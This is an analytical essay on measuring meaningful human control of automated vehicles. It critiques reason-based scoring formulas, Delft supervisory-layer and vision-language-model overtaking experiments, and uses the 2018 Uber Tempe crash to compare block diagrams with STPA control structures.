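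Multiplying the scores still lets a strong score partly make up for a weak one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 from two scores of 0.4. Taking the minimum avoids this, giving 0.2 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, but it ignores improvements to any score except the weakest. If car B's engineer learned more and raised tracing from 0.7 to 0.9, the product would rise from 0.35 to 0.45, but the minimum would stay at 0.5. The minimum seems better for deciding whether a car meets both conditions, because better tracking shouldn't make up for weak tracing.

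Adding safety to duration within the tracking score causes a similar problem. With distances in centimetres, a car that passes the cyclist at once with 20 cm on each side has a tracking score of 1.10, while a car that waits 30 seconds for 54 cm gets 1.05. The first overtake scores higher even though the car's decision rule would not allow it. Few people would accept such a large reduction in a cyclist's safety to save a driver half a minute.

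More recent scoring methods face the same choice. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score human control over cyber weapons as a weighted sum of five parts, such as how well people understand the system and whether they can override it. They recognise the danger that high scores on some parts compensate for a low score on another. In their example, a system with 0.6 for override and full marks on the other four parts scores 0.88 in total, which passes a threshold of 0.875 even though they require at least 0.93 for override. They therefore call for a check on each part as well as on the total.

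*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which proposes a governance framework for military AI agents, instead takes the minimum of six measures, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest dimension. The Delft researchers' evaluation cascade also takes a minimum, though only for tracing, so they had a stricter rule available than the one in the simulation.

### Can control come in degrees?

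Calvert and Mecacci anticipate much of this criticism. They call their choices of formula and parameter values logical but often arbitrary, warn against reading much into the absolute numbers, and invite others to propose better equations. They aimed to demonstrate a mechanism. Because they treat control as a matter of relative degree, a score of 1.96 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

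This is a fair defence of the parameter values, since someone had to choose a number for *b* and no experiment could have supplied the right one. It does not excuse a safety formula that always gives zero, because a demonstration has to work with the values it reports. The paper's abstract also claims more than a demonstration, stating that the case "shows the validity of the developed approach".

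The argument about degrees doesn't justify the sum either. A necessary condition can come in degrees and still have a minimum level. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, in practice, we may need a threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the relevant facts. An engineer can understand a car more or less well, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible for it if she understood it too little. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave open how much control a person needs to be fairly held responsible, which they say also depends on philosophical, cultural and social questions. Without such a threshold, we can use a score to rank two cars but not to establish that anyone controls either of them.

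Relative comparisons are most reliable when nothing gets worse. If a car becomes safer and quicker, and the people responsible for it understand it at least as well as before, the sum and the product both rise, whatever the exact weights. The comparison between the early and late encounters meets this condition if the reported improvements in safety, passing time and ability are correct, except that the model did not include anyone's understanding.

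The weights matter when one quantity rises and another falls. In each encounter, how much safety the car gives up for a shorter wait depends on numbers that Calvert and Mecacci describe as arbitrary. Designers of a real car would also have to choose such numbers, but they would need to justify them to cyclists as well as to the car's owner.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the simulation had helped prove that meaningful human control could feasibly be used to evaluate and design automated systems, but they called for equations with stronger empirical support. In 2025, Calvert described the taxonomies as a solid foundation for further quantification. In 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* still described empirical methods for evaluating such control as underdeveloped. This last assessment fits the evidence best, since the simulation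 contains no data from real drivers, engineers or cyclists.

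## Adding a layer of human reasons above the motion planner

In the 2020 simulation, the reasons were part of the car's rule for overtaking. Suryana's dissertation instead leaves an ordinary planner and controller in place and adds software above them that calculates how well the car's behaviour serves several people. The test again puts a car behind a cyclist, but this time the car would have to cross a line illegally to pass.

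### What 18 experts advised

Suryana's dissertation starts from the same expert interviews that gave the proximity scale some support. The 18 experts, 12 from academia and six from industry, gave reasons that fell into 13 categories. The table shows the levels at which experts expected each reason to affect the car's behaviour.

| Level | Reasons | Example of what the car should do |
|---|---|---|
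| Normative | Rule compliance, social appropriateness, environmental impact, fairness, cultural adaptation, safety, interaction with others | Protect pedestrians and occupants equally |
| Strategic | Environmental impact, fairness, efficiency, acceptance, cultural adaptation, safety, interaction with others, comfort | Plan for low speeds where there are pedestrians |
| Tactical | Rule compliance, social appropriateness, fairness, efficiency, acceptance, cultural adaptation, safety, interaction with others, comfort | Slow down visibly so that a pedestrian knows it is safe to cross |
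| Operational | Rule compliance, safety, continuous control, control transition, vigilance and readiness | Warn the driver in good time before handing over |

Safety is the only reason that appears at every level. Some others, such as environmental impact, came from a single expert. A reason's level also evidently depends a good deal on who classifies it. When the researchers classified the reasons independently, one pair agreed well on which were moral, with a kappa of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa was at most 0.22 for strategic reasons and at most 0.18 for operational ones. The researchers settled their differences by discussion.

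Suryana then showed the experts a video of a car coming up behind a cyclist who is riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but the car may not legally cross the solid double yellow lines to enter it. Suryana asked what would happen next, and some experts also volunteered what ought to happen. Six favoured overtaking, and one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, favoured staying behind. Those who favoured overtaking argued that a car sitting behind a cyclist for a long time makes the cyclist uncomfortable and disrupts traffic. Several others only predicted that the driver would take the wheel and overtake.

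When Suryana asked experts to rank the interests of the three people involved, 12 put the cyclist first, five put the road policymaker first, and nobody put the passenger first. Nobody put the cyclist last. One expert refused to rank the interests, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter.

Suryana derives three guidelines from these answers. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first. Obeying the law is the default, but a car may depart from it when following it strictly would harm vulnerable users or the wider public, provided that safety is fully maintained. Any such departure should serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people in the car. Suryana's two later programs do not yet include this order of priority, and both conflict with it.

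### An outer loop with three scores

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, describe the first program, which is also the subject of the dissertation's third chapter. It supervises two standard components. The planner searches for the path with the lowest cost, where

cost = *w*₁ × length + *w*₂ × smoothness + *w*₃ × obstacle clearance + *w*₄ × traffic rules.

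Each term is a penalty, so the third rises as the path gets closer to obstacles and the fourth rises if the path enters a forbidden area. Normally *w*₄ is so large that the planner treats the opposite lane much like an obstacle. The controller below the planner then chooses the steering and acceleration to keep the car close to the path over the next few moments.

The supervisory layer represents one policymaker, one cyclist and one driver. At every time step, it scores how well the car is satisfying each person's reason, from 0 to 1.

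| Person | Reason | Score is 1 when | Otherwise the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Compliance with traffic rules | The car is on its own side of the centre line | *e*^(−0.2*x*), at *x* metres over the line |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | The car is more than 8 m away | *e*^(−0.2(8 − *d*)) at a distance of *d* metres, multiplied by *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 5)) once the car has been this close for *t* seconds, if *t* is more than 5 |
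| Driver | Getting there quickly | The car is more than 12 m from the cyclist, or has been closer for less than 10 seconds | *e*^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), after *t* seconds within 12 m |

The table corrects a sign error in the cyclist's formula. With the formula given in the paper and in chapter 3, the score would rise above 1 as the car got closer. Chapter 4 has the correct version. The distances and times draw on studies of how cyclists and drivers behave, and so improve on the arbitrary values in the 2020 simulation.

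The layer intervenes when any of the three scores falls below 0.7. Since *e*^(−0.2 × 1.78) = 0.7, this happens when the car is more than 1.78 m over the line or inside the cyclist's 8 m, or when the driver has waited more than 1.78 seconds beyond the first 10. The planner then searches again with a lower *w*₄, so it can consider paths through the forbidden lane. The controller receives the new path and follows it as it would any other.

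The system works as a feedback loop. Sensors measure the car's distance from the cyclist, its position relative to the centre line and the time it has spent close behind. The layer converts these measurements into three scores and sends nothing to the planner unless the lowest is below 0.7. In that case, the layer requests a new plan, the planner sends a new path to the controller, the controller moves the car, and the sensors measure the result.

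The layer sends the planner only a request to replan, much like the switch for icy roads in older models of driving, whereas the outer loop of a cascade would send a target. The response described is also the same no matter whose score was too low. If the cyclist's score fell because the car was too close, dropping back would help, but the response prompts the planner to overtake. If the policymaker's score fell because the car was in the wrong lane, lowering the penalty for breaking traffic rules would make the problem worse.

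### Eighteen seconds instead of 35

Suryana and colleagues tested the layer in a simulation of a narrow two-way road. Without the layer, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The policymaker's score remained at 1, the driver's fell almost to 0, and the cyclist's fluctuated but gradually declined.

With the layer, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner produced a path through the opposite lane, and the car overtook and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dropped during the manoeuvre, and all three returned to 1 afterwards.

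This shows that the layer can be added to an existing planner and controller without rebuilding either. It is weaker evidence for the value of reasons, because the car without the layer was in effect forbidden to overtake. A timer that lowered *w*₄ after about 12 seconds would have produced much the same result. The trigger also fits poorly with the experts' advice, because the car broke a traffic rule once its driver had waited too long, although the cyclist may have benefited as well.

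The formulas also have odd consequences. On a road with 3.5 m lanes, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 m over the line. Its policymaker score is 0.705, so it could drive there indefinitely without triggering the layer. Passing a cyclist at 1.5 m gives a cyclist score of only 0.27, and no car could stay 6.2 m away while overtaking on such a road, so every overtake meets the layer's condition for replanning. In the simulation the car sensibly completed the manoeuvre anyway, but a layer that had to keep all three scores above 0.7 at all times would have prevented it.

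Suryana and colleagues say that the layer signals when people's reasons conflict but does not resolve the conflict. They left the problem of choosing systematically between alternative paths for later work, and took it up in a companion paper.

### Scoring each path

In the second program, the planner produces several possible paths, and software scores each one before the car commits itself. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, calculate the score in four steps:

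1. For each reason, score the path at every time step from 0 to 1, using formulas like those above, and take the average.
2. If a person has several reasons, combine them in a weighted average. In the test, each person has only one.
3. Combine the people's scores in another weighted average, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply the result by a balance function, *B*, which is 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 when anyone has none.

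The path with the highest final score wins. Suppose that a car behind a cyclist has three options, with the following average scores.

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Policymaker 0.6, others 0.2 | Policymaker 0.8, others 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.77 | **0.82** | 0.86 |
| Pass widely | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.76 | 0.73 |
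| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 | **0.89** |

With equal weights, the car leaves a wide gap when it passes the cyclist. If the policymaker's weight rises to 0.6, the car passes closely, because this reduces the time and distance it travels over the line. The car stays behind the cyclist only when the weight rises above 0.71. Increasing this weight a little to make the car more law-abiding could therefore make it drive closer to cyclists.

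The last three columns leave out the balance function, which is

*B* = (1 − *D*) × *M*.

*M* is the smallest weight divided by an equal share, here one third. *D* is the root-mean-square difference between the weights and equal shares, divided by 0.577 (the square root of the sum of the squared equal shares). With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, *M* is 0.6, *D* is 0.327 and *B* is 0.40. Suryana and colleagues give *B* as 0.487 for these weights, which does not follow from their formula.

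Multiplying by *B* reduces the three scores in the second set of weights to 0.33, 0.31 and 0.32. The close pass still wins because *B* depends only on the weights, which are the same for every path. *B* is meant to stop designers from neglecting anyone, but it cannot change the car's choice unless a weight is exactly zero, in which case every path scores zero and none is preferred. A cyclist with a weight of 0.001 would be formally included but ignored in practice. *B* could still help an auditor compare different sets of weights.

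Suryana and colleagues tested the method on a road 7 m wide with no oncoming traffic, where a car follows a cyclist riding at 5 km/h. The car could pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, passing with a small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option ranked first.

The experts had put the cyclist first, but a method that recommends the smallest gap does not reflect that priority, partly because it uses equal weights and partly because it averages scores over time. If a 20-second trip includes two seconds at a cyclist score of 0.3 and the rest at 1, the average is 0.93, even though the cyclist is most likely to be hurt in those two seconds. A longer trip would raise the average further. A priority for safety would work better as a filter than as a weight. The method would discard every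 path whose cyclist score ever falls below some minimum, then compare the rest. That would be closer to Suryana's first guideline, and the method allows for other ways of combining scores over time.

### Telling a vision-language model the reasons

Both programs need engineers to turn each reason into a formula, whereas a vision-language model can take the reasons as text. *CARE-Drive* tests whether human reasons influence such a model's decisions by giving it the same driving scene with and without a statement of those reasons.

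The scene is again a cyclist on a road with a double solid line. The model receives a simulated view from the driver's seat and a written description, for example that the car is 10 m behind the cyclist and has been following for 24 seconds. It must choose whether to stay behind or overtake. In some runs the prompt also contains all 13 of Suryana's categories of reason, with an instruction to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the others against each other. The researchers used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and left out newer models, such as GPT-5.2, because of cost and limited access. The table shows how often each version chose to overtake in 30 runs with no other traffic.

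| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing the two options as branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, the models never overtook, even when asked to think step by step or compare branches. So the added text clearly changed the decisions, but it is less clear which part of it did so, because the researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together. They also did not try a contrasting policy, such as one that put the law above everything except safety. Under that policy, a model that responded to the content of the reasons should have stayed behind, while one that broke the rule simply because it was given a long list of considerations might still have overtaken.

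The researchers chose the most promising set-up by how often it agreed with the experts, and they say a "clear majority" of the experts favoured overtaking. Six of the seven experts whose preference Suryana reports did, but those six are only a third of the experts interviewed. More importantly, the experts were considering an empty opposite lane, while the next test also included an oncoming vehicle or a vehicle behind. The table gives GPT-4.1's overtaking rates when it compared branches.

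| Traffic | Explanation of any length | Explanation of a few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 93% | 0% |
| Vehicle behind | 40% | 3% |

When its output length was not limited, the model overtook more often with a vehicle approaching than on an empty road. The researchers count the 93 per cent as strong agreement with the experts, and chose this set-up partly because of it. Overtaking was not necessarily reckless, since 8.5 seconds to a collision is a long gap by human standards. But an oncoming vehicle is a reason for more caution, and the experts' advice about an empty lane can't justify less caution when a vehicle is approaching.

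For the final test, the researchers kept the oncoming vehicle and varied five factors: the time to collision, whether a vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following, and the length of the explanation. This gave 120 combinations, each run 30 times. The baseline case has the shortest time to collision, the shortest following time, no vehicle behind, no hurry and no limit on the explanation's length. A statistical model fitted to the results predicts an overtaking rate of 12.4 per cent for this case. The table shows how the prediction shifts when one factor changes.

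| Change | Predicted overtaking rate |
|---|---|
| Time to collision rises from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds | 74.3% |
| A vehicle is behind | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Following time rises from 12 to 24 seconds | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded to the time to collision as we would hope, but the other results are less reassuring. A hurried passenger made it less likely to overtake. Following time, which triggered the supervisory layer in Suryana's first program, had no significant effect. A vehicle behind made overtaking more likely here, but less likely when the road ahead was empty. The limit on how many sentences the model could write in its explanation had the largest effect, although it is not a reason for or against overtaking. A car whose decision depends so heavily on that limit is not tracking reasons reliably. The final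 test always included the statement of reasons, so we cannot tell from it whether the statement made the model more sensitive to the traffic.

Response time is a further obstacle. With no limit on the length of its answers, GPT-4.1 took 17 to 20 seconds to respond, by which time the oncoming vehicle would have moved far from its original position. Short answers took about 4 to 6 seconds, and the researchers used these to drive a simulated car, which kept to the cyclist's speed while it waited for an answer. They asked for each decision twice and would have asked a third time if the answers had differed. The car overtook when the road was clear and stayed behind the cyclist when a vehicle was coming. Here the model acts as a slow tactical loop around ordinary steering and braking, which works as long as the decision can be delayed by several seconds.

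### One network from camera to steering wheel

Suryana's programs rely on separate planning and control software. In an end-to-end system, a single trained network turns camera images or other sensor data into driving actions. Tesla has described Full Self-Driving this way since version 12, released in early 2024. Michon's three levels still describe what such a car does, since it follows a route, changes lanes and steers. But an engineer may find no component for the tactical level and no connection that passes its targets to the operational level.

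That leaves the supervisory layer unable to intervene. It can still measure the distance to the cyclist and calculate its scores, but the network has no *w*₄ to lower. It is less clear whether path scoring would still work, and the Delft researchers give two answers. Suryana and colleagues say their scoring method can work with end-to-end planners, but according to *CARE-Drive*, such approaches depend on intermediate decisions that end-to-end models do not expose.

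Both can be right, depending on what the network produces. If it proposes several paths, each a few seconds long, other software can score them and choose one. If it proposes a single path, the software can accept or reject it, but needs a safe fallback if it rejects the path. If the network produces only steering and acceleration commands, the resulting path must be predicted before it can be scored. Designers who want this kind of outer loop therefore have a reason to build networks that propose paths.

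Without separate levels, engineers also have to check the inner loops differently. In a cascade, they can test the steering controller alone and confirm that it is much faster than the loop around it. With a single network, they have to test the whole car, for instance by simulating a gust of wind during a lane change and measuring how soon the car corrects its course. These tests can still show whether the car behaves as nested loops should, but a good result in one situation gives less assurance about other situations.

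Some newer models restore a level of reasoning in the form of text. Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, produces written reasoning along with its predicted actions. *CARE-Drive* points out that people wrote its training explanations after watching recorded driving, so its reasoning may resemble theirs without governing what the car does. Drawing an arrow from the reasoning to the steering on a block diagram would assume an influence that needs to be tested, for example by changing the stated reasons and observing whether the car drives differently.

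### Who sets the weights?

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine which weights are ethically appropriate, or whether they should change with the situation. They suggest that authorities could use the scores when approving a vehicle, without access to the manufacturer's source code. It might also be possible to infer the weights from a car's choices, though only roughly. In the example with three paths, if the car passes wide, one can infer only that the policymaker's weight was below 0.43, assuming that the driver and cyclist had equal weights.

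Letting each manufacturer choose the weights would leave cyclists dependent on companies whose customers are drivers. Letting drivers choose would be worse for the same reason. A regulator is better placed to set a minimum for the cyclist, but it would have to decide more than the weights, because in the example the scores matter just as much, and engineers wrote the formulas that produce them. Suryana's 18 experts were researchers and industry professionals, and none took part as a policymaker or as a cyclist whom an automated car had followed.

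Giving the law a weight at all is also strange, because a ban on crossing a line does not normally compete with a driver's impatience. Suryana and colleagues recognise that the police might regard compliance as all or nothing. If legislators want cars to cross the line in certain conditions, they can write an exception, as one expert believed British law already does for very slow cyclists. Crossing the line would then follow the policymakers' reasons instead of overriding them.

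### Full marks for staying behind

Even with well-chosen weights, a car can score well without satisfying anyone's reasons. In the supervisory layer, the driver's score is 1 whenever the car is more than 12 m from the cyclist. A car could therefore follow the cyclist at 13 m for the whole journey, and the driver's score would stay at 1 despite travelling at the speed of a bicycle and arriving late. The policymaker's score would be 1 because the car stays in its lane, and the cyclist's would be 1 because the car is more than 8 m away. With the same distances in the scoring method, this path would get a perfect score and beat every overtake, whatever the weights, since *B* is the same for all of them.

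The fault is similar to that of the image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. The score measures time spent close behind a cyclist, which usually coincides with delay, and a planner that searched for high scores would find the cases where it doesn't. An engineer could fix this formula by measuring delay directly. Other mismatches might be harder to notice, particularly if the planner could search thousands of paths instead of choosing from four.

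The simulated car also fails the counterfactual test for tracking its driver's reason. If the driver had been enjoying the view and in no hurry, the score would have fallen at the same rate and the car would still have crossed the line after 11.5 seconds, because it was responding to its designers' estimate of a typical driver's patience. On Veluwenkamp's view, the car should track whether the facts justify overtaking, rather than the driver's patience. The simulated car did no better by that standard, since it had no information about whether a delay would have any bad consequences for the driver.

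The cyclist's score comes closer to tracking a reason. A car that passes too close is dangerous whether or not the cyclist minds, so a formula based on distance can respond to the danger without information about the particular cyclist. Such scores are most credible for reasons that nearly everyone has and that sensors can measure directly. Somebody has to tell the car about reasons that vary from trip to trip, such as how much a late arrival matters.

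## What a block diagram shows and what it leaves out

A block diagram can look precise even if nobody has decided what its arrows represent. Suryana had to choose something a car could measure to turn a driver's impatience into a formula, but drawing an arrow requires no such choice. Control engineers avoid this problem with two rules. Every arrow must carry a named signal, such as a speed or a braking command, from something that produces it to something that uses it. Every loop must have a target, a sensor and an actuator, and must be able to act in time to make a difference.

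Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, lists similar conditions. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to find out the state of that process, and a model of how the process behaves. The model can be very simple. For cruise control, it only has to include the fact that opening the throttle makes the car go faster.

Checking a diagram against the two rules can reveal five kinds of fault:

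- missing feedback, where a controller receives no signal about something it needs to respond to;
- excessive delay, where the signal arrives too late for the actuator to help;
- two controllers that command one actuator, with no rule for which has priority;
- a target nobody set, so that the loop has nothing to compare a measurement with;
- an overloaded component, which has more to do, or more depending on it, than it can handle.

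The cruise control in fog had no signal for visibility, for example, and the San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

### The Uber crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

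| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman about 107 m ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software placed her in the car's path and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
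| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the software planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 39 mph |

Uber had added this one-second pause, which it called "action suppression", because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or one that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. After that, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash.

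Calvert and colleagues relied on the preliminary findings in their study of gaps in control. The software could in fact brake hard and alert the operator, but its rules prevented hard braking in this case and delayed the alert until it was too late to be useful.

### Applying the list

The table compares the final findings with that earlier account, which analysed the crash in prose using the tracking and tracing conditions.

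| Fault | What the NTSB found | Had Calvert and colleagues made the point? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback to the operator | No alert sounded when the software began to suppress braking | Yes |
| Missing feedback to supervisors | Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video | No |
| Excessive delay | The software waited for 1 second when it had 1.2 | Partly: they discuss slow human reactions, but not the pause |
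| Two controllers, one actuator | Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's software could both command the brakes, which could not rank the commands | No |
| A target nobody set | The software had no aim of making an unavoidable crash less severe | Only in general terms: the car did not respond to the reason to brake |
| An overloaded component | One operator did a job that Uber had previously given to two | Partly: they argue that people monitor badly, but do not mention the second operator |

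Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted system for avoiding pedestrians whenever its own software was driving, partly because of the conflict over the brakes and partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. This dealt with one fault on the list by removing a controller, but it also removed a safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority.

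The video signal existed but hardly ever reached anyone. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A camera that reacted to long glances could have warned her then. Uber later installed one that sounds a chime when a glance lasts several seconds and sends a report to the supervisor.

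If anything, the operator had too little to do that night rather than too much. She had to log unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road, but she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. The larger problem was that so much depended on her. The Volvo system was off, there was no longer a second operator, and Uber's software left this kind of emergency to the person at the wheel. A diagram of every path from the road to the brakes would have made that dependence hard to miss.

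This comparison makes the diagram look somewhat more useful than it is. Some of the gaps in the earlier account exist because Calvert and colleagues did not have the final findings. The NTSB also described every fault in the table in ordinary prose. The list mainly helps people search systematically. An engineer who has to write down what information passes from the camera to the supervisor, and how often, is more likely to notice that the supervisor receives almost none.

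### How much room the car needed

Numbers make a diagram more useful, particularly for delay. Suppose the car is travelling at *v*, pauses for *p* seconds and then brakes. Its deceleration grows by *j* m/s³ until it reaches 7 m/s², which takes *t* = 7/*j* seconds. The distance it needs to stop is

*vp* + (*vt* − *jt*³/6) + (*v* − 3.5*t*)²/14.

The three parts are the distances the car covers during the pause, while the braking builds up, and at full permitted braking. The table uses the car's speed when the software determined that the woman was in its path, 43 mph (19.3 m/s).

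| Braking rules | Distance needed to stop | Time before impact at which braking decision must begin |
|---|---|---|
| As on the night: 1-second pause, *j* = 5 | 59 m | 3.1 s |
| No pause, *j* = 5 | 40 m | 2.1 s |
| No pause, *j* = 20, as Uber later chose | 30 m | 1.6 s |
| What the car had | 22 m | 1.2 s |

None of these rules would have stopped the car in the 22 m available. Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, the car needs 11 m to stop under the newest rules, almost two-thirds less than at 43 mph. That is a bigger proportional reduction than both changes to the braking achieved together.

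A car can sometimes avoid someone by slowing down enough to give them time to get across, as in Volvo's simulation. But the table shows that the pause was not the main delay. After detecting the woman, the software took 4.4 seconds to determine that she was in the car's path. If it had taken two seconds, the car would have had enough room to stop even under the rules in force that night.

### A fault inside the box

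On a block diagram, most of those 4.4 seconds fall within the box that predicts where other road users will go. Uber's software made its predictions from an object's type and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them stationary. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for such crossings and they routinely encountered them.

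The five-item list misses this fault because sensor data reached the software and the software could command the brakes, so every arrow in the diagram was in place. The fault violates Leveson's fourth condition, since the controller's model of the process was wrong. She attributes many accidents to such mismatches. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed after its software mistook a noisy signal for a landing and shut down the engines during the descent.

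A wrong model therefore belongs on the list as a sixth item, and organisations can have one as well as software. Uber's managers relied on operators to follow the ban on phones, even though occasional video reviews had caught 18 of them breaking it between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, but still seldom checked the other operators.

### The control structures that engineers already use

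Leveson calls her more developed version of such a diagram a hierarchical safety control structure. Each level imposes safety constraints on the level below and receives feedback about whether those constraints are working. Her general example for a regulated American industry runs from Congress through regulators and company managers to the people and machines that operate the system. One side of the diagram covers development and the other covers operation.

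Her arrows are less precise than those in a diagram of cruise control, since a regulation can't be measured the way speed can, but they still have definite contents. Regulations, certificates and work procedures go down, while incident reports, audits and risk assessments come up. An auditor can check whether a company received an incident report and how long it took to arrive. The lines for tracking and tracing in Calvert's framework don't stand for signals, so they can't be checked in this way.

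Engineers use these structures in a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Identify scenarios that could lead to losses.

For the third step, Leveson gives four ways a command can be unsafe. A controller may issue a harmful command, omit a necessary one, issue it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. At Tempe, the software omitted hard braking and sounded its alert too late. Uber had been worried about a harmful command, hard braking for a false alarm. Engineers using the method must consider all four ways together, so they can see that a pause which reduces one danger increases another.

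The method also pays particular attention to overlaps between controllers. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred where people or departments worked on the same thing, although such areas were only a small part of the total. She also warns against changing one part of a system without adjusting the others as needed. Uber did this when it moved to a single operator while supervisors still rarely checked the video.

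Yang, Di and colleagues, a team that includes staff of the Chinese carmaker FAW, apply the method to Level 3 and Level 4 driving. They look for hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, and they note that guaranteeing safety by testing alone would take billions of miles. They say a key challenge in the second step is finding a suitable control structure. The analysis can find faults only in what the diagram includes, so a diagram of the Tempe crash with only the car and its operator would leave out the unwatched video.

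These structures are better for preventing accidents than the diagrams of meaningful human control because they specify more of what has to happen. But they start from losses that people want to avoid, whereas the tracking condition covers any relevant reason, such as a passenger's wish to take a particular exit. They also treat responsibility as an assigned task. That helps establish whose job it was to review the video, but the tracing condition also depends on what that person understood and accepted.

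### Reasons without effects

A signal matters in a block diagram because of its effects, whereas a reason can count in favour of an action without affecting anything. For several seconds, the woman in the road was a strong reason to brake but had no effect on the brakes. A diagram can show that the effect was missing, but it cannot show that the car ought to have braked.

Likewise, the diagram shows the pause as a one-second delay. To judge whether it was justified, someone has to weigh the danger of braking hard unnecessarily against the danger of braking too late to avoid hitting a person. The NTSB accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but concluded that, without other safeguards, Uber's emergency braking rules made testing more dangerous.

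Engineers can partly overcome this limit by recording the justification next to the target. In Leveson's structure, developers pass their design rationale and assumptions on to the people who operate and maintain the system. A note that the pause existed to prevent false alarms would not have settled whether that reason was good, but it would have given reviewers a claim to test. When Uber removed the pause at speeds of up to 25 mph, it reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms.

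### Responsibility and missing arrows

When software hands a car to a driver, the driver becomes the source of the steering commands, but responsibility does not move in the same way. Uber gave its operators the job of handling emergencies but remained responsible for whether this arrangement was sensible. People can also be responsible for the absence of an arrow in the diagram. A supervisor who should have reviewed the video, for example, can be criticized because no information reached them.

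The NTSB identifies the causes of a crash, but its rules prevent it from assigning fault or blame. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. An investigator could mark all of these factors on a diagram and still not know how to divide the blame between the operator and her managers.

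A diagram with times on it can still rule out some unfair accusations. Nobody could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, so it would be wrong to blame the operator for failing to. However, the late alert does not by itself excuse the operator, because the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react without any alert.

The final findings also change part of the argument about tracing. Calvert and colleagues were unsure whether the drivers in their three cases had enough training. This operator had completed at least three weeks of training that covered the system's limitations, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge about the system as a factor. It remains doubtful whether she could judge her own ability to keep watching a car that seldom needed her, and the diagram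 has no arrow for that judgment.

### When an arrow only means "influences"

Calvert and Mecacci caption their first diagram "Influence of tracking and tracing on automated vehicle control". An arrow that means "influences" has no unit or delay, and nobody can check whether its signal has stopped arriving. Such an arrow is almost impossible to draw incorrectly, but it can hide a fault. Uber could have honestly drawn one from its cameras to its supervisors, and the loop would have looked closed even though the supervisors watched the video only now and then.

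There is still a good case for loose diagrams. Early in a project, nobody knows what all the signals will be. A strict rule about signals might also lead engineers to leave out regulators and the public, whose influence is real but hard to specify. Flemisch and colleagues intend their "big picture" map to help designers balance local and global perspectives, which it can do without being a working model.

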